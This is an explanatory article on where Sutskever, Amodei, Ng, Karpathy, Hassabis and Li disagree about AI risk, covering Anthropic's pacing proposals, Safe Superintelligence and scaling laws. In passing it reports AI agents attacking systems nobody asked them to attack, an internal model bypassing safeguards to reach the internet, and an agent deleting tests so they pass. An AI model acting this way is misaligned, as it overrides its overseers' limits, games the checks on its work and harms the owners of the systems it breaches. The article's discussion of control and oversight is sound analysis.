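# Where the Second Generation of Deep Learning Leaders Disagree About AI Risk

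## Who these leaders are and what they are arguing about

The second generation of deep learning leaders are the researchers who became prominent between about 2006 and 2015, as neural networks came back into favour. They built much of what people now call AI, and they publicly disagree about whether it could end in catastrophe. Six of the best known are Ilya Sutskever, Dario Amodei, Andrew Ng, Andrej Karpathy, Demis Hassabis and Fei-Fei Li.

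Deep learning is a way of making software that learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The programmer sets up a neural network, a large collection of adjustable numbers (parameters) arranged in layers, then trains it by running examples through it and adjusting the numbers to improve its answers. The idea goes back to the 1950s, but by the late 1990s most AI researchers had lost interest in it, because networks with many layers were hard to train and simpler methods usually did as well. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun kept working on it, and they later shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize. They are the first generation of the deep learning revival, which people usually date to 2006, when Hinton and two colleagues published a practical way to train deep networks one layer at a time.

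### The six

Li and Sutskever both contributed to the result that convinced the rest of the field to take up deep learning. Li led the team that built ImageNet, a collection of millions of hand-labelled photographs that became the standard test for image recognition. In 2012 Sutskever, then Hinton's student, entered the ImageNet contest with Hinton and Alex Krizhevsky. With five guesses allowed per picture, their deep network missed the right label about 15 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent for the runner-up. Within a few years nearly everyone in computer vision had switched to deep networks. Li is a professor at Stanford and runs World Labs, a company she co-founded in 2024 to build models of three-dimensional space. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and was its chief scientist while it built the GPT models. He left in 2024 and now runs Safe Superintelligence, a company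 he co-founded that year.

Ng co-founded Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, in 2011, and later led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu. He has probably taught machine learning to more people than anyone else, first through Coursera, which he co-founded. He now runs DeepLearning.AI, an online school, and AI Fund, which starts and finances AI companies.

Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and sold it to Google four years later. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Its AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which the American Academy of Arts & Sciences describes as a fifty-year-old problem. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. He is still chief executive of Google DeepMind, and in July 2026 he called for a new American body to screen the strongest models, as Axios reported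 in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

Amodei is the borderline case under the definition. He trained as a physicist and came to deep learning only in 2014, when he joined Ng's laboratory at Baidu. He made his name later at OpenAI, where he led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. In 2021 he co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and he is its chief executive.

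Karpathy took his doctorate under Li, was a founding member of OpenAI, and ran the computer vision team behind Tesla's Autopilot until 2022. After that he was best known as a teacher, and his explanatory videos drew a large following. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic's pre-training team, as Axios reported in *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026), so he now works for Amodei, and the affiliation given in older articles is outdated. Many of his most quoted remarks about AI date from before the move, when he had no employer to speak for.

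The six used the same methods, and several have taught, hired or worked beside each other, so it is hard to attribute their disagreement to one side not understanding the technology. Their commercial interests don't neatly separate the two sides either, since all six stand to gain if AI does well.

### The terms they use

A chatbot's training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of existing text and other data. Given "The capital of France is", it should put a high probability on "Paris". To make billions of such predictions accurately, the model has to learn grammar, facts and some ability to reason. Pre-training gives it most of its general knowledge.

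Scaling means improving a model by using more computation, more data and more parameters while keeping the method broadly the same. GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3, released a year later, had a very similar design but 175 billion parameters, and it could do things that GPT-2 mostly could not, such as translating a sentence after seeing a few examples in the prompt. Much of the argument about the future concerns how much more scaling can improve models.

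Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. For example, a model might attempt the same mathematics problem a hundred times while a program checks each final answer. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely. DeepMind built its early reputation on this method, with a system that learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score. Developers now use it after pre-training to teach language models to reason and carry out long tasks.

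That second stage produced agents, which are AI systems that use tools and take many steps towards a goal with little human direction. If someone asks about a bug in a program, a plain chatbot gives advice, while an agent opens the files, edits the code, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass.

Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Suppose the agent in that example deletes the tests because that is the quickest way to stop them failing. It has followed the instruction as worded without doing what the programmer wanted. In a small program, this is a nuisance that the programmer soon notices. The worry is about systems whose work people can no longer easily check.

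A model has open weights when its developer publishes its trained parameters, known as weights, so that anyone can run and modify it. Other developers keep the weights on their own computers and sell access to the model. With open weights, a hospital can use a model without sending patient records to an outside firm. But a criminal can also train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

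The last term, recursive self-improvement, describes a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do it faster. Karpathy's new job is a modest real example of the first half, since he is helping to start a team that uses Claude to speed up pre-training research. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on numbers that nobody yet knows. If the next model takes twelve months to build and each model halves the time needed for its successor, the gaps between models are 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on, which add up to less than 24 months however many models follow. But if each improvement is also twice as hard to find as the one before, the two effects cancel and progress stays steady at one model every twelve months.

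Two levels of AI capability come up constantly in this debate. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that can do or learn nearly all the mental work people do. Definitions vary, and some disputes about when AGI will arrive are really about what the term means. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at most mental work.

### What a crux is

A crux is a question that, if a person answered it differently, would change their overall conclusion. People are bad at arguing about their cruxes.

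Suppose a couple, Ruth and Omar, are looking at a house beside a river. Omar wants to buy it and Ruth doesn't, and they spend three hours one evening arguing about whether the price is fair. The next day a surveyor values the house at exactly the asking price. Ruth still says no, because she expects the river to flood the ground floor within ten years. Omar still says yes, and admits he would have paid more. The price wasn't a crux for either of them, since settling it didn't change either one's mind.

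Now suppose the council shows Ruth its plans for a flood wall and she changes her mind. Flooding was her crux, but it might not be Omar's. He may like the view enough to put up with flooding, in which case no evidence about the river could have changed his mind.

If Ruth also hates the commute, it would take both the flood wall and a new railway station to change her mind, so neither question is a crux by itself. The argument over AI is lopsided in the same way. Someone who expects catastrophe because several things will all go wrong should give up that forecast if any one of them turns out not to happen. Someone who doubts all of them can sincerely concede one and be no more worried than before. So a leader who concedes a point without changing their verdict isn't necessarily being stubborn.

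### The statement of 2023

The *Statement on AI Risk* is the best-known public document that divides AI researchers by their view of the danger. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released the one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wanted to make the gravest dangers easier to discuss and to show experts who took them seriously how many others did too.

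Hassabis, Amodei and Sutskever, three of the six, signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. Karpathy, Ng and Li were not on the list of signatories as it stood in October 2024. The first generation also split. Hinton and Bengio headed the list and LeCun, then at Meta, did not sign, as DW noted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*. The organisers confirmed each signature by email or in person, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), so the names are fairly reliable.

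The signed sentence gives no probability or date for extinction, does not explain how it would happen, and proposes no remedy beyond making the risk a priority. People with very different expectations were therefore able to sign it. Hinton told the Financial Times in February 2024 that a 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity within twenty years would be a reasonable figure to give governments, as recorded in AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI*. Lila Ibrahim, a Google DeepMind executive who also signed, told Fortune (2026) only that the odds were "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess. Hassabis and Amodei signed while running companies that were trying to build the systems in question.

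Some direct evidence on why people sign such statements comes from a study of a different text. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, had published a longer open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec wrote to 143 people, most of them among the letter's earliest signatories, heard back from 37 and interviewed 21. Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter warned about. They signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line".

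This was a student project with a small, self-selected sample, and a one-sentence statement leaves much less to disagree with than a long letter does. Still, Vardi also signed the extinction statement, as did three other people whom Struckman and Kupiec quote. Their reasons for signing the earlier letter differed. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, thought there might be only one chance to get something right with this technology. Phillip Isola of MIT stressed that competition drives companies to hurry, and Alessandro Saffiotti, in Sweden, hoped to alert the public and politicians to uncontrolled use.

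A missing signature is even weaker evidence. A researcher might not sign because extinction sounds like fantasy, because the subject draws attention away from harms already happening, or because he or she generally dislikes open letters. Three of the six signed in 2023 and three did not, but their reasons have to come from what each of them has said and written.

### Four harms and four questions

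These leaders disagree partly because the phrase "AI risk" covers at least four different harms. The plainest is human extinction. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, which might lead to extinction or to a world where people survive but are no longer in charge. Misuse means that a person uses a capable system to do harm, such as releasing a virus or shutting down a power grid, and it can happen even if the system follows instructions. Concentration of power means that a few companies, states or people control the strongest AI.

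A remedy for one of these harms can leave another unchanged or make it worse. Aligning AI perfectly with its user's wishes would remove most of the danger of losing control, but it would also give a dictator a large, tireless and obedient staff. So two leaders could agree on how likely each of the four harms is and still sound like opponents, because one is thinking of extinction and the other of monopoly. One person can also hold several of these fears. In a 2017 talk that AI Impacts quotes, Amodei said that things could go badly through alignment problems or through power ending up with the wrong people or governments, and added that a civilisation that never built AI might not survive either.

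When the leaders are talking about the same harm, they are most likely to disagree on four questions. The first three mainly concern extinction and loss of control, and the fourth mainly concerns misuse and concentration of power.

1. Will current methods soon reach general intelligence? If they will not, there may be decades in which to prepare, and today's models may be poor guides to the systems that matter.
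2. Will capable systems become agents with aims of their own? A system can be very able and still do nothing except what someone asks of it, and whether it stays that way as it grows more able is in dispute.
3. Can alignment be solved along the way? Engineers made aircraft safe by building them, watching them fail and fixing them, which works only if the early failures are survivable.
4. Is openness or concentration the greater danger? Publishing the weights of a powerful model puts it in the hands of people who would misuse it, and withholding them leaves it with the few who could afford to build it.

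## Three overall views of the danger

The six leaders' public views fall into roughly three groups. Amodei and Hassabis want to build very powerful AI, believe it could go catastrophically wrong, and now say the industry should slow down. Sutskever also expects superintelligence and fears it, but he thinks it needs ideas nobody has yet, and he co-founded a company to look for them away from commercial pressure. Ng thinks extinction is not a realistic risk and wants governments to regulate harmful uses of AI but not the technology itself. Li is closer to Ng than to the others, though not as close as people often assume, and Karpathy doesn't fit well in any of the groups.

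### Amodei and Hassabis: build it, but slow down

Amodei's fears are easier to understand alongside his hopes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the benefits, each year of delay would mean many deaths that AI could have prevented, so he needs a strong reason to ask for a delay. The dangers he lists are loss of control, people misusing AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. He also fears that authoritarian governments will build powerful AI first, which is his main reason for not stopping development.

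At an Axios event in Washington in September 2025, Dario Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. On a podcast in 2023, he had put the chance of something going wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. Both figures cover more than extinction, since they presumably include a lasting dictatorship or a collapse that people survived.

By November 2026 Amodei was arguing, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that the size of the risk depends mostly on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their models, and that good choices can make it very small. He rejects the idea that building AI is like throwing dice with some fixed chance of disaster. This is compatible with the 25 per cent, because he can think disaster quite likely on the present course and also think that more careful development would reduce the risk.

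Amodei now wants to slow AI development, but he thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so he compares studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

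Two developments in 2026 persuaded him that the industry needs that time. He writes that progress has become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, later published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

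The other development was the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. It did little damage, but Amodei thinks that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm behaving the same way could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He doesn't show how he arrived at the date or the sum, and both could easily be wrong. His case for slowing down still holds if they are wrong, as long as these systems' abilities are growing faster than their reliability.

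#### The three steps

In the September essay, Amodei proposes three steps, which he says need not be taken strictly in order. First, he wants each leading AI company to host a team of outside evaluators with about as much access as an employee has. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Banking has a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Second, he wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Governments would have to help, because the law restricts agreements between rival companies. Third, he wants democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

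Anthropic committed to working with the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The company already published hundreds of pages about the risks of its models, but Amodei conceded in the essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, identified this as the essay's most important admission. In October Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices.

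#### The proposed law and the 14-day wait

The November essay turns the plan into an outline for an American federal law. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises its five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. A company would assess the risks every time it starts training a frontier model or starts using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
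2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test the models and could block internal training as well as release.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, as in the September plan.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability unless their safety and security had improved to match.

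Amodei wants this law to be a minimum. States could pass stricter rules in most areas, and a company that obeyed the federal law would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

The speed limit is the most original of the five. Amodei defines full recursive self-improvement as AI models building their own successors with no human intervention or understanding. He thinks no model can do this yet, but one may be able to soon, and any company that allowed it would be acting dangerously. But AI companies have used models for years on routine jobs such as writing code to filter training data, and he doesn't want to ban those. The law would therefore have to restrict some uses and allow others, and he would do this with a waiting period. After a company trained a significantly more capable model, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to make future models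 more capable, and a government agency could lengthen the wait.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. During those two weeks, its safety and security researchers can use the new model, but the people working on its successor cannot.

Anthropic has also postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company will wait longer if it is unhappy with its progress on safety by then. It plans to use the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei said no safety incident prompted the decision. Anthropic has paused the release of new frontier models to the general public until it has better classifiers, the programs that detect attempts at misuse. It is moving more than 100 technical staff into alignment, security and safeguards,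 and by its own count has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

#### Is 14 days trivial?

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about AI risk for years, thinks the waiting period is close to worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that Anthropic will train six more generations of Claude before people can no longer stop AI. He also assumes, generously, that no progress happens during each 14-day wait. The policy would then add only 84 days. In September he had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei was proposing to slow to 50. After the November essay he revised the 50 to 85, and he himself recommends stopping the car.

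By the same calculation, the wait that Amodei wants the law to require does much better. Six waits of 60 to 90 days total 360 to 540 days, which reaches the lower end of the "extra year or two" that Amodei said would make a real difference.

Häggström's generous assumption matters a lot, because research doesn't stop during a wait. The company carries on with its previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the proposal in a computer model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. These numbers depend on one model of a process that nobody has observed from start to finish. But it is hard to dispute that research would continue during a wait, and this suggests that a waiting period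 alone, even at the length Amodei proposes for the law, would not give him the time he says he wants.

Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and a small first step, and says Anthropic may lengthen it. He is starting small because of competition. American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so he regards even the six-week postponement of the next model as very substantial. On this view, a long wait by Anthropic alone would mostly hand the lead to companies that didn't wait.

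That is a fair reason for not adopting 90 days alone. It doesn't explain very well why the number is 14, when the company has just accepted a delay three times as long, though a delay that recurs with every model does set a company back more than a single one. Häggström rejects the reasoning altogether. He thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to postpone it, whatever the competition does. Whether he is right depends on how dangerous the competitors are. If they would do the same work less carefully, Anthropic's absence might make things worse. If they are all about as dangerous as Anthropic, it can at least stop adding to the danger itself.

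Investors were not alarmed. Anthropic's shares, which it had first sold to the public on 19 November, rose by about 8 per cent on the morning of the announcement.

#### The race to the top

Amodei's wider defence of building dangerous technology is what he calls a race to the top, in which Anthropic adopts a careful practice and other companies copy it because customers, journalists and above all job candidates reward it. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in it. He has also said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months and refused business from firms under Chinese control, as evidence that it will make sacrifices for its principles (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*).

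Being in front strengthens this influence but also speeds up the whole field, as Amodei admits. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. That is a bad trade if, as he believes, even the best current practices are far from adequate. He also complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make AI safe. This is the weakest point in the case for building slowly, because the rest of the case assumes that time spent on safety will produce safety.

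The policy writer Anton Leicht raised a more practical objection two weeks before the November essay. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) wrote that nobody knew what pacing meant or how to enforce it, which allowed its supporters to claim benefits that might never appear. Amodei's waiting period is at least definite enough for other people to test, although the results were not very favorable when Gould and Bostock did so.

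#### Where Hassabis stands

Hassabis supported the September call within hours, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, according to Parekh. Hassabis had already been leaning that way in January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. On a panel with Amodei, he said it might be better for society if AI arrived somewhat more slowly than he expected. When a Bloomberg interviewer there asked whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it, he said he thought so.

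Hassabis's stated position is more favorable to a pause than that of Amodei, who calls one both undesirable and infeasible. They differ less in practice, because Hassabis attached a condition that nobody expects the world to meet.

He has thought about international bodies for longer than Amodei has. For several years he has proposed a joint research centre for the last steps towards AGI, modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The watchdog he called for in July 2026 would be led by the United States. That looks like a concession to what governments might accept, since an American body could begin work while governments were still negotiating where to base a treaty organisation.

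He usually names two harms, bad actors using AI for destructive ends and systems slipping out of control as they become more autonomous. He declines to estimate their probability because he thinks a number would suggest precision that nobody has. In a podcast interview in July 2025, he said only that the risk was definitely "non-zero" and probably not negligible.

### Sutskever: superintelligence, but by another route

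Sutskever fears how powerful AI could become. In July 2023, while still at OpenAI, he and his colleague Jan Leike announced a new research team and warned that superintelligence could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". He has not publicly given a probability for either outcome. In November 2025 he said he expected the kind of system he has in mind, one that learns as well as a person and then becomes superhuman, in 5 to 20 years.

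He gave that estimate in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, where he also described what could go wrong. He said that if a powerful enough system pursued a sensible-sounding goal very single-mindedly, people might not like the results. This could happen even if the system weren't malicious and its makers weren't careless. For Amodei, the danger depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. Sutskever would probably agree that those choices matter, but he keeps returning to the power of the systems themselves. He said it would be a real help if someone could cap the power of the strongest systems, though he didn't know how to do it.

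#### The plan for Safe Superintelligence

In June 2024 Sutskever and his co-founders, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, announced that their company, Safe Superintelligence, had one goal, to build a safe superintelligence, and would sell nothing else along the way. People in the industry call this a straight shot. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google instead release a new model every few months, watch what happens, and use the proceeds to help pay for the next one.

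By November 2025 the company had raised $3 billion and had turned down an offer from Meta to buy it, though Gross left for Meta. Patel pointed out that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 to 6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever answered that his company has no customers to serve, while larger firms spend most of their computing power on running models for users and much of their research effort on product features. The gap in resources left for research is therefore smaller than it looks, he argued. He added that showing a new idea works doesn't require the largest computers. The network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 ran on two graphics chips.

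Sitting out the market only works if the missing ingredient is an idea. Sutskever thinks it is, because he expects present methods to improve somewhat further and then stall. If applying more computing power to present methods is enough, a company that sits out the market will lose.

#### The case for and against a straight shot

When asked why anyone should build superintelligence directly, Sutskever gave arguments for and against. In favour, he said that companies in the market have to join a rat race, which forces them to make difficult trade-offs. A company with nothing to sell can concentrate on research and come out when it is ready. Amodei's November essay is good evidence for this argument, because it describes a company that would like to wait 60 to 90 days but feels able to wait only 14.

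Sutskever's argument against the straight-shot plan was that the world needs to see powerful AI. He thinks watching an AI do something changes how people think, while an essay predicting it is interesting at best. He said this applies even to experts, since he believes most of them cannot really imagine the systems they are working towards. He answered "Maybe" when Patel asked whether the straight shot was still the plan, and admitted that the company might have to change course if superintelligence took a long time.

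Patel added his own objection, that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mainly through use. He could not think of an engineering field in which people had made a product safe mainly by thinking about it beforehand. Sutskever replied that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release. He imagines the first superintelligence as like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who knows little and goes out to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Its abilities would grow on the job, with room for trial and error.

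I don't think the reply fully meets the objection, as the example of the 15-year-old illustrates. A gradual release lets people correct an AI whose early mistakes are small. If the AI is already much quicker than its teachers when it is released, there may not be many small mistakes to learn from.

Sutskever seems to feel some of this himself. He said that over the previous year he had come to place more weight on releasing AI early and in stages, and that this might change his company's plans. By the end of the interview, his strategy was much closer to Anthropic's, and the remaining difference was mostly his technical bet. Amodei also wants outside evaluators inside every frontier company, but a company with no products gives outsiders very little to examine until late in development.

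#### What he expected others to do

Sutskever also made a prediction that people can now check. He said that AI's mistakes still kept it from feeling powerful to the people building it. Once it did feel powerful, he predicted, the companies would become much more paranoid about safety, fierce competitors would begin to cooperate, and governments and the public would want to act.

A year later, much of this has happened. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026 after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, which is close to the cap Sutskever had wished for.

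The prediction came true, but the systems that frightened these companies came from the approach he expected to run out, which is slightly awkward for him. He gave his estimate of 5 to 20 years in November 2025, before the acceleration that Amodei describes, and may have changed his view since.

### Ng and Li: regulate the uses

Ng has said much the same thing about extinction for over a decade. In 2015 he compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In December 2023 he told a United States Senate forum that the chance of AI causing human extinction was roughly one in 10 million over a century (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*).

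In *The Precipice* (2020) the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that an asteroid or comet destroys humanity's future this century at about one in a million. Ng's estimate for AI is a tenth of that. Amodei's 25 per cent is two and a half million times Ng's estimate, but it covers any very bad outcome. Even if only one in a hundred of those outcomes were an extinction, the chance of extinction implied by his figure would be 25,000 times Ng's.

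A well-informed person could arrive at one in 10 million by thinking that several unlikely things must all happen. If extinction requires four separate steps, and each has a chance of about 1.8 per cent, multiplying them gives one in 10 million. Ng would then need to be a little over 98 per cent sure that each step fails, which is confident but not crazy. However, the multiplication is only valid if the steps are independent, and they probably aren't. If AI systems develop aims of their own, for example, aligning them is also harder. If the first step makes the others likely, the chance of extinction is nearer to 1.8 per cent than to one in 10 million. This is a reconstruction, and Ng may have meant the figure only as a vivid way of saying "practically never".

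His critics tend to leave out the positive side of his argument. He thinks the realistic threats to humanity's survival are things like pandemics, climate change and asteroids, and that AI will be an important part of the defence against all of them. If he is right, slowing AI down makes extinction more likely. Amodei also hopes AI will advance medicine, so the two men disagree less about AI's benefits than about whether it brings a comparable danger of its own.

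#### Technology and applications

Ng does want regulation, but of particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. His usual illustration is an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He thinks a sensible law would strictly regulate dialysis machines and bombs without requiring the motor's maker to guarantee that nobody will ever build a weapon with it. Likewise, a language model that gives medical advice should meet medical standards, and someone who uses one for fraud should be subject to fraud law.

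Ng's comparison with a motor works well when a person chooses the use and can be held responsible for it. It works less well when a system does something nobody chose, as the agents did in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, because a motor does not act outside the appliance it is built into. Whether AI systems will do such things often enough to matter is one of the four questions. If Ng is right about that, the comparison holds.

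#### The interview of September 2026

Five days after Amodei's first essay, Ng told Bloomberg TV that warnings of extinction were "much more science fiction than science". He accused the industry of stoking fear to win publicity and shape regulation, as he thinks it did earlier in the boom. In 2023 he had told senators that large companies wanted rules that would keep new competitors out. The latest wave of alarm had begun on 8 September, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic and, in a post that reached 150 million views, accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives.

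Constantin looked into the wave and found people imitating one another, with no sign of a coordinated campaign. Even if there had been one, we would not learn much about the danger from it, because a company can exaggerate a real risk for profit or sincerely believe in one that doesn't exist. The accusation also fits some of the facts badly. Several of the most outspoken people had quit their jobs at these companies, or were critics like Häggström who want Anthropic to stop altogether. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes the safety community, once Anthropic's closest ally, as an increasingly hostile critic.

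Ng's view changed little between 2023 and 2026, while Amodei went from thinking a slowdown was pointless to asking Congress for one.

One paragraph of the European Union's AI Act lists both the kinds of risk that Ng takes seriously, such as major accidents in critical sectors, and the loss of control that he regards as fiction.

#### Li's worries

Articles often present Li as an ally of Ng, and her tone does resemble his. Before the international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, she urged governments to base policy on science rather than science fiction. Later that year she complained that public talk about AI swung between doomsday and utopia, and said both disappointed her.

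But she has never dismissed the fear of extinction as he does. She told the Guardian in November 2023 that she respected the concern and did not think it silly, but she found the risks that are "here and now" more urgent. In interviews around that time, she named disinformation, job losses, biased systems and invasion of privacy. She also worries that universities and other public bodies have too little computing power to study AI independently of the companies that sell it. She has not offered a probability of catastrophe.

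She has moved some way towards Amodei's view of what to do. In 2024 she opposed a California bill that would have made developers responsible for catastrophic harm from their largest models. After the governor vetoed it, he asked Li and two other scholars to lead a working group on what the state should do instead. In its draft report of March 2025, the group said it was unsure whether the people who warn of the most extreme risks are right, but that if they are, the consequences of doing nothing now are extremely serious. The group recommended more openness from developers, assessment by outside experts, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents.

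Li was one of several authors, so some sentences may not be hers, but she put her name to recommendations that overlap heavily with the first three of Amodei's principles for a federal law. These recommendations go well beyond regulating particular uses of AI. Someone who thinks extinction is speculative can still want outsiders to inspect AI companies, because inspections would also find more ordinary failures.

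### Karpathy in between

Karpathy sounds like a sceptic, and for much of 2025 he was best known for telling people to calm down about AI. In October, on the podcast where Sutskever appeared a month later, he called that year's agents unimpressive and said he expected it to take about a decade to make them work properly. He described AI as the latest stage in a long history of automation, with no sudden break.

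Patel then asked what superintelligence would be like, and Karpathy said the most likely outcome was a "gradual loss of control and understanding". In this scenario, people would hand more and more work to AI systems, and fewer and fewer people would understand how it all fitted together. Eventually several competing systems, rather than one machine that had seized power, would be acting largely by themselves, with some going rogue and others fighting them off. This is quite a dark forecast for someone with a reputation for calm, and he gave it matter-of-factly.

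He said he feared that humanity would end up on the sidelines, comfortable and useless, like the passengers in the film *WALL-E*. His remedy, also his own, was much better teaching, which he hoped would let people keep up. He was running a small education company at the time. Teaching is a reasonable response to the slow decline in understanding that he thinks comes first, though a strange one to rogue software.

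In January 2026 tens of thousands of AI agents began posting to one another on Moltbook, a social network built for them. Karpathy called it the most incredible thing of its kind he had recently seen. After others accused him of hype, he wrote that he did not know whether it was leading to a coordinated "Skynet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. But he was sure it was a "computer security nightmare at scale", and he advised people not to run such agents on their own machines.

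So he agrees with Amodei that people may lose control of AI, but he expects it to happen slowly and messily. In public he has focused on practical failures, much as Ng does, and he has not published a probability of catastrophe. His move to Anthropic gives him a direct stake in the argument about pace, because the company's 14-day wait now holds back exactly the kind of work his team does. The move doesn't settle where he stands, since people join companies for many reasons.

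## Whether current methods reach general intelligence soon

Amodei expects AI to outdo Nobel Prize winners in most fields within a year or two, and thinks companies can build it by doing more of what they already do. Sutskever said in November 2025 that current methods would improve for a while and then stall, and that a system that could learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. Both views go back to measurements that OpenAI researchers published in January 2020, when both men worked there.

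### What the scaling laws measure

Developers training a language model track a number called the loss. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The loss at that point is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the developers average this over a large amount of text the model has not seen. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. A model with a loss of 2 typically gives the right token a probability of about 13.5 per cent.

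Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes on anything from 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text. Amodei was one of the colleagues and guided the project. They found that the loss L depended on the amount of computation C in a very simple way, as long as the model was the right size and had enough text to learn from:

$$L = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

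Here C₀ is a constant. Raising the computation a hundredfold multiplies the loss by 100^(−0.05), or about 0.79, which is a cut of about 21 per cent. Raising it tenfold cuts the loss by 11 per cent, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much computation.

Small improvements in prediction compound over a passage of text. If the loss starts at 2, a 21 per cent cut brings it to 1.59 and raises the typical probability of the right token from 13.5 to about 20 per cent. The probability of predicting ten tokens in a row correctly becomes about 60 times higher.

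The regularity of the gains impressed people more than their size. The trend held as computation grew by a factor of 100 million, and the design of the network hardly mattered. A network with 6 layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48. Companies could therefore train small models and use the results to predict how a much larger one would perform. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) describes how OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss this way, from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its computation. Sutskever told Patel that companies love scaling because it is a very low-risk investment, whereas nobody can promise that researchers will come up with something.

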